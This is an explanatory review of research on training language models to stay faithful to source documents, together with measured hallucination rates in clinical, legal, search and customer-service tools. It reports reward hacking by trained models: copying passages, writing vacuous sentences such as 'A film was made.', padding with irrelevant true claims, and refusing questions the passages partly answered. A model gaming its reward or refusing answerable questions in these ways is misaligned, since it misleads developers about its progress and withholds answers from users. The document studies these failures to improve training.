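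Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered ASQA's ambiguous questions, and the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences the model copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. At those rates, an answer with 20% copied sentences earns an average reward of 0.87, and one with 80% earns 0.94.

Copied sentences are less likely to contain errors. Among the 131,087 sentences that Pham and colleagues took from RAGTruth, human annotators had found errors in 1.9% of the copied ones and 12.2% of the others. The checker's higher scores for copied sentences are therefore justified, but a model can raise its score by copying more while still making just as many mistakes in its own words.

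### What training did to the answers

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table, exact match is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the reply. An empty sentence is one of the model's own sentences that the checker accepts when given only the question.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
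|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

With plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers got much worse. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence written by the model itself, up from 15%. ASQA questions have several valid answers, so a 14-word reply often leaves some out.

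After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B exploited the reward in a different way. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its exact match was 0.5. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who tracked only copying would have thought training had gone well.

A KL penalty kept Qwen's copy share near its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. Making the penalty stronger doesn't solve this. In the ideal solution to the penalised problem, training multiplies an answer's probability by an amount proportional to e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Pham and colleagues used 0.04, so if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 12. A larger β reduces that factor for good answers and shortcuts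 alike.

The copy penalty subtracted 0.071 times the copy share from the reward, just enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. The model then refused to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions, yet its average faithfulness score was still 92.0. Even if every other answer scored 100, the refusals averaged at least about 88, so the checker must have accepted most of them. Across all the models and question sets in the study, 47% of the refusals after this training were on questions the passages at least partly answered.

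DPO also increased copying. When Pham and colleagues paired answers with nearly equal copy shares, the trained model's copy share still rose to 44.9%. The checker gives higher scores to sentences that stay close to the passage, even when they aren't verbatim, so the pairs still favoured that closeness.

### Crediting only the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). It gives each sentence a credit between 0 and 1, and a sentence must pass three tests to earn any:

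- **Copying.** Less than half of the sentence may lie in verbatim matches with the passages.
- **Emptiness.** The checker must not accept the sentence when it sees only the question. "The patient takes apixaban" fails if the question already mentions that.
- **Support.** The checker must give a probability *p* above 0.5 that the passages support the sentence.

The credit is then

credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5

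A sentence to which the checker assigns a probability of 0.60 earns a reward of 0.26, while one at 0.90 earns 0.85. This encourages the model to write sentences that the checker scores highly rather than ones that barely pass.

ASC also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the model writes two answers of three sentences each. Both contain two supported sentences in the model's own words, but the remaining sentence is copied in the first answer and unsupported in the second. The ordinary reward is 1 for the first answer and 0.67 for the second, so GRPO gives every sentence in the first an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second −1. This reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the second answer's two supported sentences. The reward also encourages shorter answers, since deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to 1.

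ASC compares all six sentences with one another. If each of the four good sentences earns full credit, the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The good sentences then have an advantage of +0.71, and the copied and unsupported ones have −1.41. A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence earned credit. The only extra check is one call for each of the model's own sentences to test whether that sentence is empty.

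### How much the method helped

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, three of which they had not used in training. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC cut the error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves by a median of 38%, and answers contained a median of 46% more supported sentences of this kind.

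The table shows averages over the five question sets for two of the models. Each cell gives the error rate of the model's own sentences, the number of its own sentences per answer that are supported, and the refusal rate. The sentence reward compares sentences as ASC does, but gives full credit to any sentence the checker accepts, including copied and empty ones.

| Training | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
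|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.7% / 2.2 / 4.9% | 17.9% / 1.1 / 4.7% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% / 2.0 / 23.3% | 12.5% / 1.1 / 4.0% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.9% / 1.2 / 79.7% | 12.2% / 1.4 / 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% / 2.2 / 11.8% | 10.7% / 1.0 / 4.0% |
| ASC | 2.9% / 3.0 / 0.2% | 10.9% / 1.6 / 0.7% |

Every model wrote the most supported sentences of its own with ASC, but the sentence reward had a lower average error rate with three of the four models. Pham and colleagues exclude many of those results because the sentence reward increased copying by more than 3 percentage points, which they count as a shortcut. The median rise was 3.8 points, so the comparison is sensitive to that limit. Among methods without a shortcut, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations with a 3-point limit, but in only 8 with a 10-point limit.

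The increase in supported sentences also overstates the benefit to readers, because many of the new sentences replace copied or empty ones. On the three question sets with reference answers, the share of key points covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Two model judges rated ASC's answers about equal to the untrained models'. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs, human annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with the rest tied.

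The annotators also checked individual sentences that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in answer to 250 questions from ELI5, a set that asks for long explanations. They found 24.8% of its own sentences unsupported after ASC, compared with 33.2% before. This is a reduction of about a quarter, smaller than the 38% reduction the automatic judge measured on the same question set.

The copying test compares only exact words, so a model could pass by changing a few words. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it. After ASC, models wrote fewer close paraphrases of the passages in 17 of the 20 combinations.

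### Questions the passages do not answer

ASC handles unanswerable questions poorly because it discourages some abstentions that a doctor needs. When a letter contains no kidney result, "There is no kidney result in the letter" is a correct reply, but it earns no reward if the checker finds no passage that supports it or if the checker accepts it from the question alone.

On ELI5, the automatic judge found the answer in the passages for only 248 of the 1,000 questions. Qwen3.5-9B fully refused to answer 4.3% of the questions before training and 0.3% after ASC, even though its prompt included an instruction to say when the passages lacked the answer. These figures exclude answers in which the model acknowledged only a partial gap, so it may have acknowledged more gaps than they indicate.

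When ASC models answered questions that the untrained models had rightly refused, only 5.5% of their own sentences were unsupported. They apparently wrote accurate sentences about other information in the passages. When the judge preferred one response, it was the refusal in most cases. A doctor who asks for a patient's last creatinine result and gets an accurate paragraph about apixaban may not notice that the result is missing.

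The rise in refusals under the other methods is also not clearly a fault, even though it is labelled a shortcut. The judge found that the passages lacked answers to 79% of the questions refused by models trained with the KL penalty and 94% of those refused by models trained with the sentence reward. A hospital would want many of those refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with training that teaches a model to refuse when the passages lack the answer.

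### Rewarding only answers without detected errors

Two related methods apply more to open-ended factuality than to answering from supplied documents. The models answer from memory, and a checker compares their answers with web pages during training.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An answer scores 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. Because the checker reads the whole answer at once, it ran two to four times as fast as VeriScore, which scores each claim separately.

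Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, when trained on VeriScore, learned to write general statements that were true but not very informative. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on a general test of answer quality also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. Training with Binary RAR instead cut incorrect claims to 37.5%, and the model scored 53.9 on the quality test.

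A later version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives a theoretical reason for the difference. Error-free answers all earn the same reward, whether vague or detailed, so training with a KL penalty should preserve their relative probabilities.

Training can still favour short answers, because they are less likely to contain errors. Suppose a model writes detailed answers 80% of the time and short ones 20% of the time, and that 10% of the detailed answers and 90% of the short ones contain no error. Error-free short answers are then 18% of all answers, and error-free detailed ones are 8%. If training removed every answer with an error and changed nothing else, the share of short answers would rise from 20% to 69% (18 / 26).

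In the experiment, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. With a similar all-or-nothing reward, one of Wang and colleagues' models lost half of its supported claims. How accurate the models were to begin with may explain some of the difference. More than two-thirds of the claims in the biographies were initially wrong, so the model could cut many without losing correct ones, while most of the claims by Wang and colleagues' model were already supported.

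Binary RAR also depends on the KL penalty. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a weaker penalty, the model earned the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

Like FSPO, Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so an answer about the discharge letter could invent a creatinine value missing from the letter and still earn full reward. A developer could instead give a reward of 1 only when the letter supports every claim, but Wang and colleagues did something similar, and the number of supported claims would probably fall again.

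### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, try to block shortcuts by rewarding other qualities as well. With *F* supported claims among *T* claims in total, their reward is

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × ln(1 + *F*) + μ × preference

The first term measures accuracy and the second rewards detail. The preference is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count.

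Adding 1 to *T* avoids division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with thirty scores 0.97.

The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over six question sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
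|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail without also rewarding preference gave the highest accuracy and more supported claims, but GPT-4o liked those answers least. The model had added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Counting supported claims makes this shortcut look like an improvement, so an evaluator also has to judge whether each claim helps answer the question.

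Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model with rewards for accuracy and preference, and set the weight for detail to zero. That combination produced the best-liked answers, which had more supported claims than before training and about half as many unsupported ones.

A similar preference term could help when models answer questions from patient records. Without it, a model asked about kidney function could earn a high faithfulness score by accurately reporting all the allergies listed in the file. The preference judge would need to see the record, or it might favour an answer with a plausible but invented test result.

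### Whether copying counts as grounding

A doctor or lawyer may want the copying that ASC discourages. In "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily", five of the eight words are copied verbatim from the letter, so ASC would count the sentence as copied and give it no credit. "The patient takes 5 mg of apixaban two times a day" could earn full credit, although it adds no information and the rewording gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

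Long and colleagues train models to copy more, with healthcare among the intended uses, but warn that a model may also copy biased or incorrect text. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) partly supports training models to copy more. In the study, GPT-4 wrote answers that ranged from direct quotations to free rewriting, and 31 people evaluated the results on 480 questions. They took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrase than a quotation, and up to three times as long to verify freer answers. Only 3 of 1,383 sampled citations attached to quotations were wrong, all because the quotation was out of context, compared with 23 of 998 for answers that condensed the quotations.

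However, people found the condensed answers more useful, which averaged 33 words, compared with 57 for the quoted ones. On questions that required combining several facts, about half of the quoted answers that people marked down gave the facts but not the conclusion. Worledge and colleagues recommend quoting sources for lawyers finding and reading legal documents and for clinicians reading patient histories, and rewording them to explain a medical record to a patient.

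Copying can therefore be the right way to answer, but it provides little evidence of how reliable the model is when it summarises or draws a conclusion. A developer should measure the error rate separately for copied sentences and for sentences the model writes itself. If a single overall score rises after training, the developer can't tell whether the model makes fewer errors in its own sentences or just copies more.

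When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen with plain GRPO, it copied far more, but its answers contained many fewer of the expected facts, because any supported sentence earned reward whether or not it answered the question. Pham and colleagues concede that some applications prefer verbatim quotation and argue that an ordinary faithfulness reward already provides it, but these results suggest that such a reward isn't enough to train a model to quote well. A developer also has to reward the model for choosing the right passage.

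One experiment suggests a compromise. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained using ASC without the copying test, its copy share was 33.3%, compared with 28.1% before training. Its own sentences had an average error rate of 2.5%, slightly lower than the 2.9% with full ASC, and it wrote more supported sentences of its own than the untrained model (2.6 per answer against 2.2). This version, with an added reward for admitting when the record has no answer, looks like a better starting point for a hospital that is happy for the model to quote its records.

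## How much fabrication remains in medical, legal and business use

Benchmarks show which methods work better, but a hospital or law firm also needs to know how many errors remain in the text its staff will read. Published error rates range from about one in 750 answers to more than two-fifths of cited statements. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted, who judged it and how hard the questions were.

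### Summaries of patient records

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) studied Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records inside a hospital's software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters across seven hospitals. The researchers used 35 of the summaries to develop and test an automatic detector. The detector split the other 671 into 40,452 small facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated, or about seven per summary.

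In the test, the detector agreed with doctors on 96.95% of 295 facts. If it was equally accurate on the rest, its mistakes could shift the measured rate by only three points either way, so the true rate lies between about 9% and 15%. But the 295 facts came from five summaries, and five summaries are weak evidence for a claim about 671.

The tool used only 5.8% of a patient's notes on average. Hospital notes are repetitive, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the information was missing, but a summary can agree with the notes it draws on and still leave out a later change of dose. The output was also unstable, as only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning.

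People who checked other systems by hand reported very different rates of fabrication. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari et al., 2025) examined notes GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) covers 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers advice a model gave to primary care clinicians in Nairobi.

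| Text | Judge | What the judge counted | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epic summaries of patient records | Automatic detector | 40,452 facts | 11.79% |
| GPT-4 notes on consultations | Clinicians | 12,999 sentences | 1.47% |
| GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits | Researchers | 100 summaries | 42% |
| Advice to clinicians in Nairobi | Expert reviewers | 1,469 responses | 3.4% |

Nobody can rank the four systems from this table. The second and third rows might describe equally reliable models, because if 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, 42% of summaries with 37 sentences will contain at least one. The sources also differ, and a single conversation is much easier to summarise than years of notes. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese study that used Asgari and colleagues' framework,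 advises caution in comparing its rates with theirs for similar reasons.

The Nairobi reviewers also counted clinically inaccurate statements, so their rate combines factual errors with unfaithfulness to the source. In one response, the model stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinical note didn't mention hydration. The reviewers classed this as a contradiction of the note, but it is an unsupported addition.

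According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians judged that 44% of the hallucinations in the consultation notes could affect diagnosis or treatment. That is about 84 sentences, or one in every 155 in the notes. In San Francisco, errors scored 0.57 on average on a harm scale that runs to 7, and three scored 4 or more, meaning they could have caused permanent harm.

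Omissions were more common than inventions in both studies, affecting 3.45% of sentences in one and 47% of summaries in the other. A more recent pilot at Stanford fits this pattern. For ten weeks, 11 hospital doctors received nightly draft summaries from a system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the most common problem was missing information (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%). Making the model more faithful to its documents wouldn't have recovered some of the missing items, because they were events after the overnight draft or test results that the hospital stored outside the notes.

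None of these rates comes with a matching figure for people. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* covers a study that compared doctors' and models' accounts of 100 hospital stays. The models left out more and made more inaccurate statements, but the doctors' accounts were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Some of the doctors' "hallucinations" may have been true, because a doctor may know things that aren't in the notes, while a model works only from the notes. Still, a hospital that expects no unsupported statements from a model is holding it to a higher standard than its staff meet.

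### Reading a trial report or remembering it

A model summarising a published paper may have already seen it in training. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026), Windisch's group, which also ran the quotation experiment on cancer trials, tested how much this matters. They asked three models whether each of 250 randomised cancer trials had met its main goal, and varied what the models could read. In two conditions, they rewrote the abstract to reverse the trial's reported result, and in one of these they also supplied the paper's real DOI, the permanent code that identifies it.

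The table gives accuracy. For the rewritten abstracts, the correct answer is the false one in the text.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and rewritten abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, with the real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

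Answering "positive" every time would have scored 58.4%, so the DOI alone helped the models only slightly. Titles helped much more, partly because some state the result. A high score on real abstracts is therefore weak evidence that a model used them. The rewritten abstracts are a better test, and the models' answers matched them almost every time.

Most of Claude's errors were on failed trials that the researchers had rewritten as successes. Judging from its published scores, it got about 8 of these 104 trials wrong without the DOI and 10 with it, so memory of the paper can explain very few of its mistakes.

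The result of this controlled experiment on real documents is reassuring about contradictions. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because the models answered with a single word and the abstracts usually contained what they needed. The result also means that a falsified abstract would have misled all three models.

### Legal research and court filings

Some legal AI tools answer from memory, while others first retrieve cases and statutes. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* describes an early test of models answering from memory, with more than 200,000 queries for each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Llama 2 had the highest average hallucination rate, 88%, but all three models are long out of date.

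Legal publishers then promoted retrieval as the remedy. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) assessed the resulting products, which was difficult because the systems were closed. In the 2023 statements it quotes, Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters wrote of avoiding them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. The LexisNexis guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because a program can ensure that every cited case exists but not that the case supports the sentence citing it.

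*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations, scores these two failures separately. It takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from the set Magesh and colleagues used, and adds new questions about medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A checker then looks for the source and reads it. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

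| Share of claims that fail, without → with web search | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 85.6% → 29.2% |

Search helped a lot with medical guidelines but less with law, where GPT-5.2's small rise could be due to chance. For that model, the amount of reasoning mattered more than search. Without search, its legal failure rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting.

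Search helped most with removing invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Even with search, the cited source did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. This was partly because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they cited papers they hadn't read in full.

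The rates do not predict fabrication in a law firm or a clinic, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects, the models date from 2025, and a model that searches the web has to find its documents as well as read them. The checker is also imperfect, agreeing with people on 87.9% of judgements about content in a sample of only ten responses about research papers. Comparing the rates with and without search is more informative than either rate alone.

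Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also reappeared in later answers in the same conversation. Developers can reduce this by checking each answer's citations and removing incorrect ones from the history before the model sees the next question.

Invented citations still reach the courts. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving them by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One sanctions order cost two lawyers more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

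The tracker's count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. More use of AI and closer checking by judges could both have contributed to the rise. The count probably misses most of the subtler errors. An opponent can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument.

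### Customer service and search summaries

The lowest fabrication rates come from a narrow business system. In *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Tencent's system for answering questions from advertisers, for whom an invented web link can mean lost money or a broken rule. They trained Qwen3-32B using GRPO with rewards for matching a reference answer, following the house style, staying safe and giving valid links, with double weight on the last two. A link counts as valid if it appears in the retrieved text, or if it starts with an approved address and the page responds. The second test would accept a working link to the wrong page.

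They also changed the search step. Besides ordinary retrieval, the new system follows a graph of relationships between products, rules and procedures, which helps when an answer needs several documents. Human experts then marked every answer that contained any unsupported content. Each published rate corresponds to a whole number of answers out of the 3,000 in the dataset, so the table shows both the rate and the count.

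| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary retrieval | Graph-based retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before this training | 35 (1.17%) | 18 (0.60%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35 (1.17%) | 14 (0.47%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 (0.17%) | 4 (0.13%) |

Li and colleagues emphasise a 72% reduction in hallucinated answers, from 14 to 4. With ordinary retrieval, the same change in training cut the number from 35 to 5, or 86%. Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for most of the reduction. The graph made almost no difference to the trained model's hallucinations, though it did make the answers more complete.

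This is one of the few studies in a professional setting that isolates the effect of a training method, because the model and the documents stay the same within each column. On FaithEval passages that lacked the answer, training raised accuracy only from 44.6% to 53.4%, so the study doesn't show that the model can recognise when an answer is missing. The low rate in the table may partly reflect a knowledge base that covers most of what advertisers ask.

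Li and colleagues also ran the system for two weeks on half of Tencent's live traffic. Invented links fell from about 41 to 3 per million. The old system used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, so the live test can't show which change helped. Users clicked "dislike" 0.14% of the time, down from 0.26%, but waited 3.1 seconds for the first word instead of 2.5.

Search engines face a much wider range of questions. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results and cite web pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) both checked whether the cited pages support the summaries, and their results differ widely.

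| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March 13 to April 21 | September 16 to 18 |
| Searches | 55,393 trending searches on all topics | 3,611 realistic health questions |
| Text checked | 98,020 separate claims | 12,175 statements with citations |
| Compared with | Every page the overview cites | The pages cited for that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi, with a correction for its errors |
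| Unsupported | 11.0% | 43.3% |

The topic alone doesn't explain the gap. In the first study, health was the most faithful category, with 94.8% of claims supported, though only 74 of the overviews were about health. The health questions in the second study were longer and more conversational, and often included several details to take into account. The second study also penalised Google for citing the wrong page for a true statement, while the first accepted support from any page the overview cited. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to apply both methods to the same overviews.

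Even the 11% figure could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media or video sites, which many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also looked wrong when the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it. But when people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts, they disagreed with 2 of the 40 that had accepted a claim and none of the 60 that had flagged one. If both of those accepted claims were unsupported and the sample is typical, the true rate is nearer 15%.

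About a quarter of the unsupported claims contradicted a cited page, and most of the rest had no basis in any cited page. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim.

Agnoli and colleagues give an example of unsupported advice that would be hard for a reader to spot. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, Google's overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews on high-risk questions had no citations at all in 17.6% of cases, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

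GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against criteria that doctors had written. Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the text, so checking a health answer's citations may not show whether the answer is accurate.

Both studies measure a product that Google can change at any time, and neither tests a way to improve it. The legal risk is becoming clearer, at least in Germany. Voss reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews because the court considered the text Google's own statement.

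### Whether human review catches the rest

Hospitals and law firms usually rely on a person to catch the errors that remain. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured how well this works in a children's emergency department. An open-weight model drafted the documents for 58 discharges, and staff used standard templates for another 59. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them.

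| Error in the model's draft | Number | Removed by doctors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

So 20 of the 44 errors remained, about one for every three documents. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like an ordinary medical term. The Nairobi system made the same kind of mistake when it expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition." A hospital could avoid many of these errors by having a program expand abbreviations from an approved list and leave ambiguous ones unchanged.

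Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as having serious consequences. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as 5%. The drafts made no difference to how well families understood the documents.

The number of edits is a poor guide to how many errors remain. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a comparison of summaries from 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

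Editing can also remove useful material. In a South Korean study reported in JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency doctors worked on 50 patient cases. On a five-point scale, doctor-edited notes scored 4.23 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited AI drafts. The edited notes still scored higher than notes written without AI, for both completeness (4.23 against 4.03) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20).

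Some users don't intend to check closely. In the study of Epic's tool, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on a summary with little verification, although the detector had flagged about seven facts per summary on average. Outside medicine, reviewers have missed errors that a simple search would have caught. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government report that contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

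An organisation can test its reviewers by comparing the model's saved drafts with the signed versions and counting the errors that remain. It can also reduce the number of errors reviewers have to catch. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how a group of hospitals in Taiwan did this after a model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers first told the model not to introduce new values and required nurses to confirm every note. They considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they had the software display recorded vital signs directly instead of using the model. They kept the model for picking out findings from written reports, where it seemed more reliable.
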